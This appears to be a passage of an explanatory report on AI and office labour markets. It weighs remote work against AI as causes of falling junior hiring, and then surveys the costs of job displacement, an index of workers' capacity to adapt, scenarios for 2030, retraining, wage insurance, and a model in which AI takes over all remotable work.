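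Lambert and Schindler put the training argument into a model. The value to a firm of hiring a junior is

$$V_J = \frac{m - w + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta}$$

Here $m$ is the junior's yearly output minus the senior time spent on supervision, $w$ is the wage, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, $V_S$ is the value of a senior, $r$ is the discount rate and $\delta$ is the rate at which juniors leave. Remote work lowers $m$ because supervision takes more senior time, and it lowers $\lambda$ because juniors learn more slowly. The figures below are invented.

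| | Same office | Remote team |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output after supervision and wage | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Rate of becoming a senior | 0.3 a year | 0.2 a year |
| Value of a senior | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Discount rate plus rate of leaving | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Value of hiring a junior | $40,000 | $30,000 |

A junior is still worth hiring in the remote team, but is worth a quarter less, so the firm hires more experienced people instead. AI could also lower $m$, even when everyone works in one room, by doing the tasks that firms used to give to juniors.

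Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, tried to separate the effects of remote work and AI by their timing, since remote work spread almost three years before ChatGPT. His working paper *Same Occupations, Different Clocks* uses the Current Population Survey from 2012 to mid-2026. New workers who entered occupations suited to remote work after 2020 earned about 2% less a year than other entrants, and he found no consistent negative effect of AI, according to Temple University (2026). Mask offers other explanations for the lower pay. Workers may accept less because they save on commuting, the pandemic may have set back their education, and higher interest rates may have hit the same occupations. His result is also weak evidence on whether AI reduced hiring, because it concerns the pay of people who found work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell while base pay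 barely changed.

### Testing both causes at once

Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job postings. The data cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They counted a hire as junior if the position was in the bottom two of seven seniority levels. For postings, they measured the share that asked for three years' experience or less. In all four countries, the junior share of hires started to fall sharply in late 2022 and ended 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

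The table shows how many more percentage points the junior share of hires fell between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025 in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to each cause.

| | Each cause on its own | Both causes together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

The first column counts much of the same decline twice. Suppose the true effects are $\beta_W$ for remote work and $\beta_A$ for AI, and the two measures have a correlation of $\rho$. A study that looks only at AI will then find

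$$b_A = \beta_A + \rho\,\beta_W$$

The published estimates fit this formula if $\rho$ is about 0.66, because −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) is about −1.35. On these figures, remote work accounts for about 70% of the apparent effect of AI, while AI accounts for only 16% of the apparent effect of remote work.

By 2025 the differences were larger. When Lambert and Schindler analyzed remote work and AI separately, two standard deviations more exposure to either one predicted a relative fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. For example, compared with construction carpenters, about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts had shifted from junior to senior positions. When they analyzed both causes together, the remote-work effect barely changed and the AI effect was often indistinguishable from zero.

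A calculation with both causes learns only from occupations where they differ, such as receptionists and lawyers. This makes the estimates less precise, though the margins of error widen by at most about 55%. Lambert and Schindler ran several other tests:

- They replaced the remote-work score with a simple split between occupations above and below the middle. That alone was enough to make the AI effect statistically insignificant, while the remote-work effect survived much finer controls for AI.
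- They tried six pairings of remote-work and AI measures, in four versions of the analysis. The remote-work effect was larger in 21 of the 24 results.
- They simulated a world in which AI caused the whole decline but the AI scores were half noise. The analysis wrongly blamed remote work in fewer than 5% of the runs.
- They compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 with firms that had a similar mix of occupations but had not. The remote firms' early-career share fell by roughly 1.0 to 1.3 points more.

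The simulation covers only random errors, and the AI scores may be wrong in a systematic way. The remote-work measure is based on what employers actually offered, while the main AI measure is based on what raters in 2023 thought a language model could do. The first kind of measure will often predict hiring better, even if both causes matter. The data also end in 2025, before AI agents became common at work. In the comparison of firms, some of the junior jobs lost at remote firms may be due to AI, because Schubert found that remote hiring led firms to adopt it.

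Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on their payroll records, following the same method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring after they accounted for remote work. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Juniors are defined by age in the payroll data and by job level in the LinkedIn data, so a 38-year-old who retrains as a programmer is junior only in the LinkedIn data. Neither sample represents the whole economy, because the payroll records cover ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms, and LinkedIn's users tend to have office jobs.

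### Clerical jobs and young people without degrees

Dominski and colleagues used the nationally representative Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. They tested whether employment of workers under 30 fell more between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026 in occupations where their AI exposure score had risen more. For each standard deviation of that rise, about 12 points on their 100-point scale, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%. The number of older workers did not change significantly. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT shows almost no difference.

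Unlike Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they could use workers' own reports of their remote work. When they accounted for the change in remote work since 2023, the decline was 7.6%, almost as large as before. Accounting for how common remote work already was at the start reduced it to 5.7%, and accounting for both reduced it to 4.7%. The lowest estimate, based on remote hours, was 4.4% and not statistically significant. At least half of the decline therefore remains in every test, though the margins of error are wide.

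Office and administrative support jobs accounted for 42% of the estimated decline, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations, where exposure rose most, accounted for 2%. The decline was about 10% among young people without a degree and about 3% among young graduates, though the estimate for graduates is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

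This helps reconcile the studies. Emanuel and colleagues looked only at graduates, and their case that remote work cut the hiring of young workers rests on jobs such as software engineering. The case that AI did so is strongest in clerical work, where many employees have no degree. The payroll records show a similar split. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell whether or not the job was highly exposed to AI. In occupations with few graduates, it fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

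There are two reasons to be cautious about the 8% estimate. About two fifths of it comes from occupations that did well and whose exposure rose little, such as nursing, and an ageing population could explain part of their growth without AI. The estimate also jumped from about 3% for the three years ending in late 2025 to about 8% for the three years ending in early 2026. AI agents spread at work during those months, but two quarters of data are too few to show that they caused the jump.

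### Fewer entrants, with few extra layoffs

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26, and the insurer normally hires 25 new ones. If it hires only 20 a year and lays nobody off, the group will shrink to 95 after one year and 80 after four, a fall of 20%.

Most studies suggest that the difference between exposed and other jobs came from reduced hiring rather than more departures. In the payroll records, young workers left their employers less often after 2022, and this decline was at least as large in exposed jobs as in others. Dominski and colleagues found no rise in unemployment among young people who had worked in exposed occupations, but fewer people moving into those occupations from outside employment. Atkinson and Yamco found the same in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a January 2026 analysis for the Federal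 Reserve Bank of Dallas. The chance that a young person joining the labour force immediately found work in a highly exposed occupation had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, while layoffs showed no pattern by exposure.

They also point out why unemployment figures can miss this. The Current Population Survey records unemployed people under their last occupation, so an unemployed computer science graduate who last worked in a café and never found a programming job counts as a café worker. This is also a problem for Emanuel and colleagues. Their explanation is about people whom firms don't hire, but unemployment within an occupation mostly counts people who have already worked in it.

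The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) measures the share of people without work who find a job each month, without breaking the results down by occupation. From January 2023 to January 2026, the rate for people who were not looking for work, such as students, fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Within this group, it fell by 20% among those aged 16 to 24 and by 23% among people with only a high school diploma, but did not fall among college graduates. Among college graduates who were looking for work, however, the rate fell by 30%. In the 2007–2009 recession, by contrast, job-finding rates fell at every level of education. The Fed's economists conclude that something structural may be changing, and list AI, cuts in technology and government contracting, and immigration among the possible reasons, without choosing one.

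*Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues at the French central bank, similarly reports that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations that AI can most easily perform or assist. Contract terminations also fell, and firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. The central bank's summary does not mention remote work, so Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) is giving its own interpretation when it presents the findings as proof that remote workers are the first to be replaced.

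Layoffs may be starting among graduates, even though they don't explain the fall in employment among young workers. Dominski and colleagues found that unemployment among graduates from exposed occupations rose by about half a percentage point at every age, although the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in those occupations also grew. A California study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

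Some researchers doubt that young workers face a special problem. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet's finding that in highly exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior jobs have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Studies of administrative records from the Nordic countries found little effect on young workers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds in the Current Population Survey that the number of young people in exposed jobs has clearly declined in relative terms but hardly changed in absolute terms. These results make a large, universal effect of AI unlikely and fit better with a moderate one that varies between countries and occupations.

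### If remote work opened the way for AI

Lambert and Schindler consider remote work the more hopeful explanation, because managers can learn to train people at a distance. If AI is to blame, they think governments may need stronger measures, such as wage subsidies. But if David Deming is right that remote work prepared office jobs for AI, both causes contributed, with remote work coming first.

Suppose an insurer went remote in 2021, moved its claims into a digital queue, bought AI to handle the simple ones in 2025, and then stopped hiring trainees. Without the AI, it would still need trainees, and if it had stayed in the office, it might not have been able to use the AI. If so, both causes were necessary, and there is no correct way to divide the lost jobs between them. A study like Lambert and Schindler's would probably attribute the losses to remote work, because they would appear in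 the occupations that went remote, even though AI now does the trainees' work.

Data on individual firms could separate these possibilities. The table shows what each explanation predicts for junior hiring.

| Type of firm | Only remote work matters | Only AI matters | Remote work opened the way for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, uses AI | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Remote, no AI | Falls | No change | No change |
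| In the office, uses AI | No change | Falls | Falls less |
| In the office, no AI | No change | No change | No change |

Firms that adopted either AI or remote work, but not both, are the most informative. Researchers don't yet have the data to compare them at scale. ADP hides its clients' identities, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't add information on which firms use AI, and Lambert and Schindler had no measure of AI adoption as broad as their measure of remote work. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. But those firms are also more likely to be remote, and they may have adopted AI because they already planned to hire less.

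The next two years of payroll data will also help separate the two explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the steady widening of the gap as a sign that a passing pandemic shock did not cause it. That argument is weaker against remote work, which has lasted. As in the insurer with 100 young employees, a single permanent cut in hiring widens the gap for four years, until every employee aged 22 to 25 has joined under the new policy. Hiring in exposed jobs began to fall behind after 2022, so if a one-time shift to remote work was the main cause, the gap should stop growing by about 2027. If it keeps widening after that while remote work holds steady, AI will be the more likely explanation.

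## How well do displaced office workers find new work, and what helps them?

Most office workers who lose a job find another, but those who have to leave their occupation often earn less for years. About 70% of the US workers most exposed to AI work in occupations where people have the savings and skills to cope relatively well with losing a job. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical workers and mostly women, would find it much harder to cope. Retraining usually makes up only a small part of the earnings they would lose. Insurance against lower pay has worked well for older workers, but nobody has tested either remedy on a large wave of AI job losses.

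### What a lost job costs

The classic estimate comes from a 1993 study of Pennsylvania by the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They followed people who had spent at least six years with an employer and left when it made large cuts in the early 1980s, and compared them with long-serving workers who kept their jobs. On average, the displaced workers lost about 25% of their old salary a year, and the loss was still there more than five years later. This figure includes the raises they missed. For example, if a worker's pay falls from $50,000 to $42,000 while that of similar colleagues rises to $54,500, the loss is $12,500, or 25% of the old salary.

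A 25% loss is probably too high for a typical office worker today, because the study covered long-serving staff during a deep industrial slump. Korinek, Jones and colleagues put the usual loss for displaced workers who find new jobs at 10% to 20% in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. Most of the losses fall on people who change occupation.

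Studies disagree on whether educated workers lose more than others when they are displaced. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews the research and cites a US study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages and high school dropouts lost 3%. A Swedish study found smaller losses among the more educated. Age has a more consistent effect. Americans aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to find new work after losing a job than those aged 35 to 44.

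### Why losses are larger when a whole occupation shrinks

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $50,000, of which $3,000 comes from knowing one firm's customers and systems and $9,000 comes from skill in bookkeeping. If the firm closes, other firms still need bookkeepers, so the new job might pay $47,000, a loss of 6%. If software takes over bookkeeping everywhere, the bookkeeper also loses the $9,000 and earns $38,000, a loss of 24%.

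Research on past job losses supports this account. Christopher Huckfeldt found in 2022 that lasting earnings losses occur mainly among people who move to a less skilled occupation. A 2023 study by Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, because employers wanted new computer skills that displaced workers didn't have. In another study in Manning and Aguirre's review, workers who moved to more demanding jobs caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding ones never did.

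Finding any job also takes longer, because many people with the same skills are looking at once. Korinek and colleagues model an office worker's monthly chance of finding a job as

$$f = h_O + \mu\, h_E$$

where $h_O$ is the monthly hiring rate per searcher in office and professional work, $h_E$ is the rate elsewhere, and $\mu$ is how effective a search outside one's own field is compared with a search inside it. From US data for 2010 to 2019, they estimate that $\mu$ is only 0.17. The first row below is close to the model's normal conditions, and the other two are invented.

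| | Hiring rate in office work | Hiring rate elsewhere | μ | Monthly chance of a job | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 18% | 21% | 0.17 | 21.6% | 4.6 months |
| Office hiring halves | 9% | 21% | 0.17 | 12.6% | 8.0 months |
| Office hiring halves and changing field gets harder | 9% | 21% | 0.04 | 9.8% | 10.2 months |

The first row of the table applies to staff who lose their jobs because one firm closes. The other rows are closer to what workers face when their occupation shrinks. Clerical workers are also the most likely to move into a different kind of work. Among unemployed people who find a job, 28% of sales and office workers find it outside office and professional work, compared with 10% of managers and professionals.

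### How to measure the ability to adapt

Two people with equally exposed jobs can be in very different positions if they lose them. A marketing manager with a year's savings can wait for the right job, while a 58-year-old secretary with little saved may have to take the first one. Manning and Aguirre therefore scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the US workforce, on four measures:

- the median worker's savings, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, after subtracting unsecured debt;
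- how well the occupation's skills transfer to other work;
- how densely packed jobs of all kinds are in the areas where its workers are;
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which counts against it.

Savings mainly reduce hardship, since there is little evidence that people who can afford a longer search end up with better pay. To measure transferable skills, the researchers compared O\*NET's ratings of skills and work activities for each pair of occupations. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of occupations $i$ and $j$, $N_j$ for the number of jobs in occupation $j$, and $g_j$ for its projected growth over ten years, the score is

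$$T_i = \frac{\sum_j N_j (1+g_j)\, s_{ij}}{\sum_j N_j (1+g_j)}$$

Suppose there were only two other occupations. One has 2 million jobs, is expected to grow by 10% and has a similarity of 0.9. The other has 1 million jobs, is expected to shrink by 10% and has a similarity of 0.6. The score is (2.2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) / 3.1, or 0.81. Large and growing occupations count for more because transferable skills help workers only if employers are hiring.

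The four measures have different units, so Manning and Aguirre converted each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average worker's occupation. They then took the plain average. These z-scores are invented:

| | Clerk | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Transferable skills | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Density of local jobs | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Share aged 55 or over, sign reversed | −0.8 | 0.4 |
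| Average | −0.45 | 0.75 |

Finally, they ranked the averages. If 20% of workers were in occupations with an average below −0.45, the clerk's adaptive capacity would be 20 out of 100.

### Who scores well and who doesn't

Exposure to AI and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the quarter of the workforce least able to adapt, compared with about 9.3 million if the two measures were unrelated.

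| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks (general) | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

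According to the published scores, the 6.1 million work in ten occupations, and the first three in the table account for five million of them. Most of the others are also clerical, such as payroll clerks and court clerks, but the group includes 469,000 insurance sales agents. The total depends on the researchers' cutoff. Receptionists, who score 30, fall just outside it, and including them would raise the total to about 7.1 million.

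About 5.2 million people in the group, or 86%, are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a summary published by Brookings. The group's share of workers is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerical staff. It is low in San Jose and Seattle. But the differences are small, since the group makes up between 3.1% and 5.2% of workers in 90% of the 927 areas studied.

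### What the index cannot show

The index doesn't predict who will lose a job. Manning and Aguirre chose its four parts because they mattered in earlier waves of job loss, and nobody has been able to check it against a large wave caused by AI. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

Two of the four parts could fail in such a wave. A secretary's skills are closest to those of clerks and receptionists, whose jobs AI also threatens. The growth projections help only if they already account for AI. Density could also fail to help, because the densest cities have the most office work that AI could affect. A laid-off analyst in New York has many possible employers nearby, but they could all cut back at once.

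Age may be less of a handicap than the index implies. If 30% of an occupation's workers are over 55, it can shrink by about 3% a year through retirement, without layoffs. This hurts people who would have been hired to replace the retirees, and the index leaves them out because they don't yet have an occupation. Scores are also averages for each occupation, so a recently divorced marketing manager with no savings still gets 100.

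### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the US economy. They don't present them as predictions or assign them probabilities. The model covers what they call cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. These account for 62% of employment, or roughly 100 million people. The table lists the assumptions, then the results.

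| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
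| *Results at the start of 2030* | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive jobs, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (normally 2.9%) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive workers' pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

A 3.9% fall is about 4 million jobs, and a 21.5% fall is about 22 million. We can't tell from current data which scenario is closest, because all three start from the same mid-2026 figures and diverge mostly after 2027. The typical answers in a survey of 10,980 US adults produced results close to the substantial scenario. The median respondent expected a worker displaced by AI to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

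In the extreme scenario, unemployment depends heavily on how quickly pay falls. If pay adjusted at once, cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If pay adjusted very slowly, they would earn 2.8% more than without AI, but unemployment would reach 24%. A low unemployment rate would therefore be poor evidence that office workers were doing well.

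The model probably understates what individuals would lose, because it assumes that a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. It also assumes no rapid progress in robotics, and such progress could hold down the pay rises the model forecasts for other workers. Its cognitive group is much broader than office work and includes nurses, although Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version, suggests nursing as a job displaced coders might move to. Some outside economists doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how powerful people expect AI to be. The scenarios are most useful for working out how much help workers would need at each level of disruption.

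### What retraining achieves

The most reliable evidence comes from trials that offered training places at random. David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff combined 56 such US studies in a review for Anthropic. Being offered a place raised a person's chance of employment by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person offered a place. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a review of 40 programmes, found a similar gain of 2.6 percentage points in the chance of finding a job. *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?* (Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues, 2025), a wider review of 102 trials of job programmes, found that only a third of the estimated effects were positive and statistically significant.

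Someone who earned $50,000 and now earns 15% less has lost $7,500 a year, so the average programme's gain of $1,000 would make up about an eighth of the loss. Programmes that are designed with employers in a growing industry and place people directly into jobs there have raised earnings several times as much, but attempts to copy them have often failed.

The results of training look much better for exposed workers. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people whose training was funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main US programme, with similar people who received only job-search help. Trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024, mainly by moving to less exposed jobs. In the paper's August 2025 version, people who trained for jobs that use AI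 heavily gained 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training, so teaching displaced office workers to use AI is not obviously the best course.

A gain of $12,000 a year is twelve times the average in the randomized trials, and probably too large to generalize. People who choose training may be more determined than those who don't, and employers were unusually short of staff in 2022. Karen Ni, one of the economists, pointed out in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) that the trainees were mostly displaced workers on lower incomes. That makes the findings more relevant to clerks than to lawyers.

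*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analyzed 23 million records from a US retraining programme and found that only about 5% of participants received any training. Afterwards, 45% returned to the industry they had left and 27% to the same occupation. The paper scored each person from −1 to 1, with half the weight on the change in pay and half on moving to less routine work, and the median score was 0.01. This overstates the results because it leaves out people who were still unemployed. Apprenticeships had the best results, but only 2% of the programme's training involved one.

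Jacobs and Canedy mostly measured what happens to people who get only advice, so their result doesn't contradict the better result for trainees. They also measured routine work rather than AI exposure, so a warehouse worker who became a bookkeeper could count as a success.

The programme is also small, funding about 200,000 training vouchers a year at an average of $2,500 each. If a tenth of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers lost their jobs, giving each of them a voucher would take about three years' supply. Giving them training places at $13,000 each would cost about $8 billion.

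### Insurance against lower pay

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. The United States offered it to people aged 50 and over under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The insurance paid up to half the gap between old and new wages for up to two years and didn't require training, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. Someone whose annual pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 could get $5,000 a year.

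In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who lost a job just before turning 50 with those who lost one just after. The two groups were much alike, but only the older one qualified for wage insurance. They found that the insurance raised employment in the short run and total earnings in the long run, mostly because people spent less time out of work. It also paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower spending on benefits.

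The main worry about wage insurance, according to NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, is that people will accept unsuitable jobs and be stuck on low pay when the payments stop. The higher total earnings suggest that this wasn't the usual outcome. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that insurance and the programme's training may have similar long-run effects. Insurance might then be the better first offer to a 55-year-old secretary, who has less time to benefit from a long course.

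The payments replace little of the loss. If the $10,000 gap lasted ten years, two years of insurance would cover a tenth of it. The benefit comes from getting people back to work sooner, so it depends on jobs being available. The test is also most informative about people close to 50, and the scheme excluded anyone whose new job paid more than about $50,000, which would rule out many office professionals.

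Trade Adjustment Assistance also failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026), partly because workers had to prove that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Proving that AI caused a particular job loss would be harder, since even economists with millions of payroll records disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated. It would be simpler to insure everyone who loses a long-held job, whatever the cause.

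### Help for people or help for places

Governments can also support local areas, for example with tax credits for employers there. A 2013 study by Matias Busso, Jesse Gregory and Patrick Kline found that federal Empowerment Zones, which subsidized jobs in poor city neighbourhoods from 1994, raised employment in those neighbourhoods. Training is less useful where nobody is hiring, and Jacobs and Canedy found that its success depended on the local economy.

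But jobs can return to an area without going to the workers who were displaced. Areas hit by Chinese imports eventually regained as many jobs as they had lost, but the new jobs went mostly to other people. A local aid programme judged by the number of local jobs would have looked successful there.

Help for displaced clerical workers would also be hard to target by place. In an area with 100,000 workers, the vulnerable group would usually number between 3,100 and 5,200. A programme that helped only the areas near the top of that range would miss most of the people who need help, many of whom live in big cities. Small state capitals may be an exception, because the government can employ much of the clerical workforce there and could retrain its clerks before buying software to automate their work.

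Some aid to displaced workers helps them move. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) examines Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose cases were assigned almost at random to officials, some more lenient than others. Workers whose cases were approved earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. In the worst-hit regions, they were also more likely to change industry and move to areas with better prospects.

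### Matching the remedy to the cause

For young people who can't get a first office job, the right remedy depends on why firms stopped hiring them. Lambert and Schindler's model of what a junior is worth to a firm makes the difference clear. In the invented example used earlier, a junior was worth $40,000 in an office and $30,000 in a remote team, partly because remote juniors learned more slowly. If the remote team taught its juniors as quickly as the office did, but still spent as much senior time on them, the value would rise to

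$$\frac{3{,}000 + 0.3 \times 60{,}000}{0.3 + 0.3} = 35{,}000$$

That closes half the gap without public spending. Managers could do it by bringing juniors and their mentors into the office on the same days, or by scheduling the feedback that people at neighbouring desks give spontaneously. The company that Emanuel and colleagues studied resumed hiring beginners when its offices reopened, as the model predicts.

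Suppose AI does most of the tasks that juniors used to learn on. A junior in the office might then cost the firm $6,000 a year more than they produce, instead of bringing in $6,000, and their value would fall to $20,000. Sitting closer to a mentor wouldn't restore the lost output. A subsidy of $12,000 a year would offset the loss, but it would also go to firms that would have hired anyway. If 80 of every 100 subsidized juniors would have got the job regardless, each extra job would cost $60,000 a year. Paid apprenticeships have the same problem, though they do require the employer to teach.

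Both remedies depend on the firm still wanting experienced staff. If AI takes over senior work as well, there is little point in paying firms to train people for it, and income support matters more. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues estimate that keeping cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI would require transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off.

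Most help isn't designed for people who never got a first job. Wage insurance requires an old wage to compare with the new one, and unemployment benefits usually require a work history. Until economists can say how much of the hiring decline is due to AI, the safest choice for this group is probably a paid apprenticeship in the same room as experienced colleagues, because it would help whether or not AI is the main cause. The cause is clearer for the clerical workers in the vulnerable group. Most already have years of experience, so better training of juniors would do little for them.

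## Can displaced office workers move into physically tied work?

Some can, but few seem to have done so yet, and the move usually requires several years of training or a large cut in pay. It suits a 25-year-old much better than a 55-year-old. Most physical jobs that people can start within weeks pay less than clerical work, and most that pay well require a licence. At least one prominent estimate of AI's potential economic benefits nevertheless assumes that half of all displaced remote workers will make the move.

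### An economy in which AI does all remotable work

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI asked how much the US economy would grow if AI took over every task that people can do remotely, which he put at 34% of the total. He used a formula that economists call a production function:

$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

- $Y$ is total output.
- $R$ is the amount of remote work, whether people or AI systems do it.
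- $N$ is the amount of non-remote work, which only people do.
- $\alpha$ is the weight of remote work in output, here 0.34.
- $A$ is general productivity, which scales everything up or down.
- $\rho$ sets how easily one kind of work can stand in for the other.

Economists usually express $\rho$ as the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. When $\sigma$ is below 1, each kind of work is a bottleneck for the other. Barnett illustrates the difference with farming and textiles. Farming once made up most of the economy, but its share shrank as machines took over, and it is now between 1% and 2% of US output. Textiles grew in importance as they were mechanized during Britain's Industrial Revolution. If $\sigma$ is below 1, remote work's share of the economy will shrink as it is automated, as farming's did. If $\sigma$ is above 1, remote work will become more important, as textiles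 did.

In the model, AI raises $R$ by a factor of 100 to 1,000, the equivalent of tens of billions of digital workers. Barnett also assumes, rather than estimates, that about half of the people AI displaces switch to non-remote work, which raises $N$.

### Is the elasticity high or low?

Barnett considers an elasticity of 0.5 pessimistic and one of 10 more realistic. His main evidence is that about a third of US workers switched to remote work early in the pandemic, in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. When he fitted the formula to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, though he advises great caution with that number.

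The pandemic is weak evidence on whether extra office work could replace physical workers such as bricklayers. The tasks that moved online were mostly those suited to remote work, while farms, hospitals and supermarkets kept people on site, so the pandemic showed how well office work can be done from home. Government spending also propped up the economy, and GDP figures may have missed a loss of quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

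He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most fell between 1 and 3, though correcting for publication bias suggested about 4. But skill is a poor proxy for whether a job can be done remotely, since surgeons have degrees and work on site, while many clerks who could work remotely have no degree. The elasticity between occupations may be a closer match. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) uses a value of 1.34, taken from earlier research.

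The pessimistic figure of 0.5 comes from how easily people swap food for other goods. The value could be lower, because some estimates of how easily industries swap one input for another are close to zero.

The elasticity may also fall as AI spreads. Suppose an economy produces tax advice and brick houses. When AI makes advice cheap, people buy more of it and total output rises quickly. Once they have all the advice they want, only more houses would make them better off, and more AI doesn't build houses. An elasticity estimated from small changes may therefore be far too high for a hundredfold change.

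### What happens to output and pay

The following calculation is not Barnett's. It puts round numbers into his formula, with every quantity set to 1 at the start. Of every 100 workers, 34 do remote work and 66 do physically tied work. AI multiplies remote work by 100, and half of the 34 move, so 83 people now do the work that 66 did and $N$ rises to 83/66, or 1.26. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and output becomes

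$$Y = \left[\frac{0.34}{100} + \frac{0.66}{1.26}\right]^{-1} \approx 1.9$$

In the model, employers pay workers what one more worker would add to output. Relative to its starting level, pay is then $(Y/N)^{1/\sigma}$ for physically tied work and $(Y/R)^{1/\sigma}$ for remote work.

| Compared with 1 at the start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.34 | Elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output if half move | 1.9 | 10 | 31 |
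| Output if nobody moves | 1.5 | 9.2 | 31 |
| Pay in physically tied work, if half move | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Pay for remote work, if half move | 0.0004 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Physically tied work's share of all income (66% at the start) | 99% | 39% | 4% |

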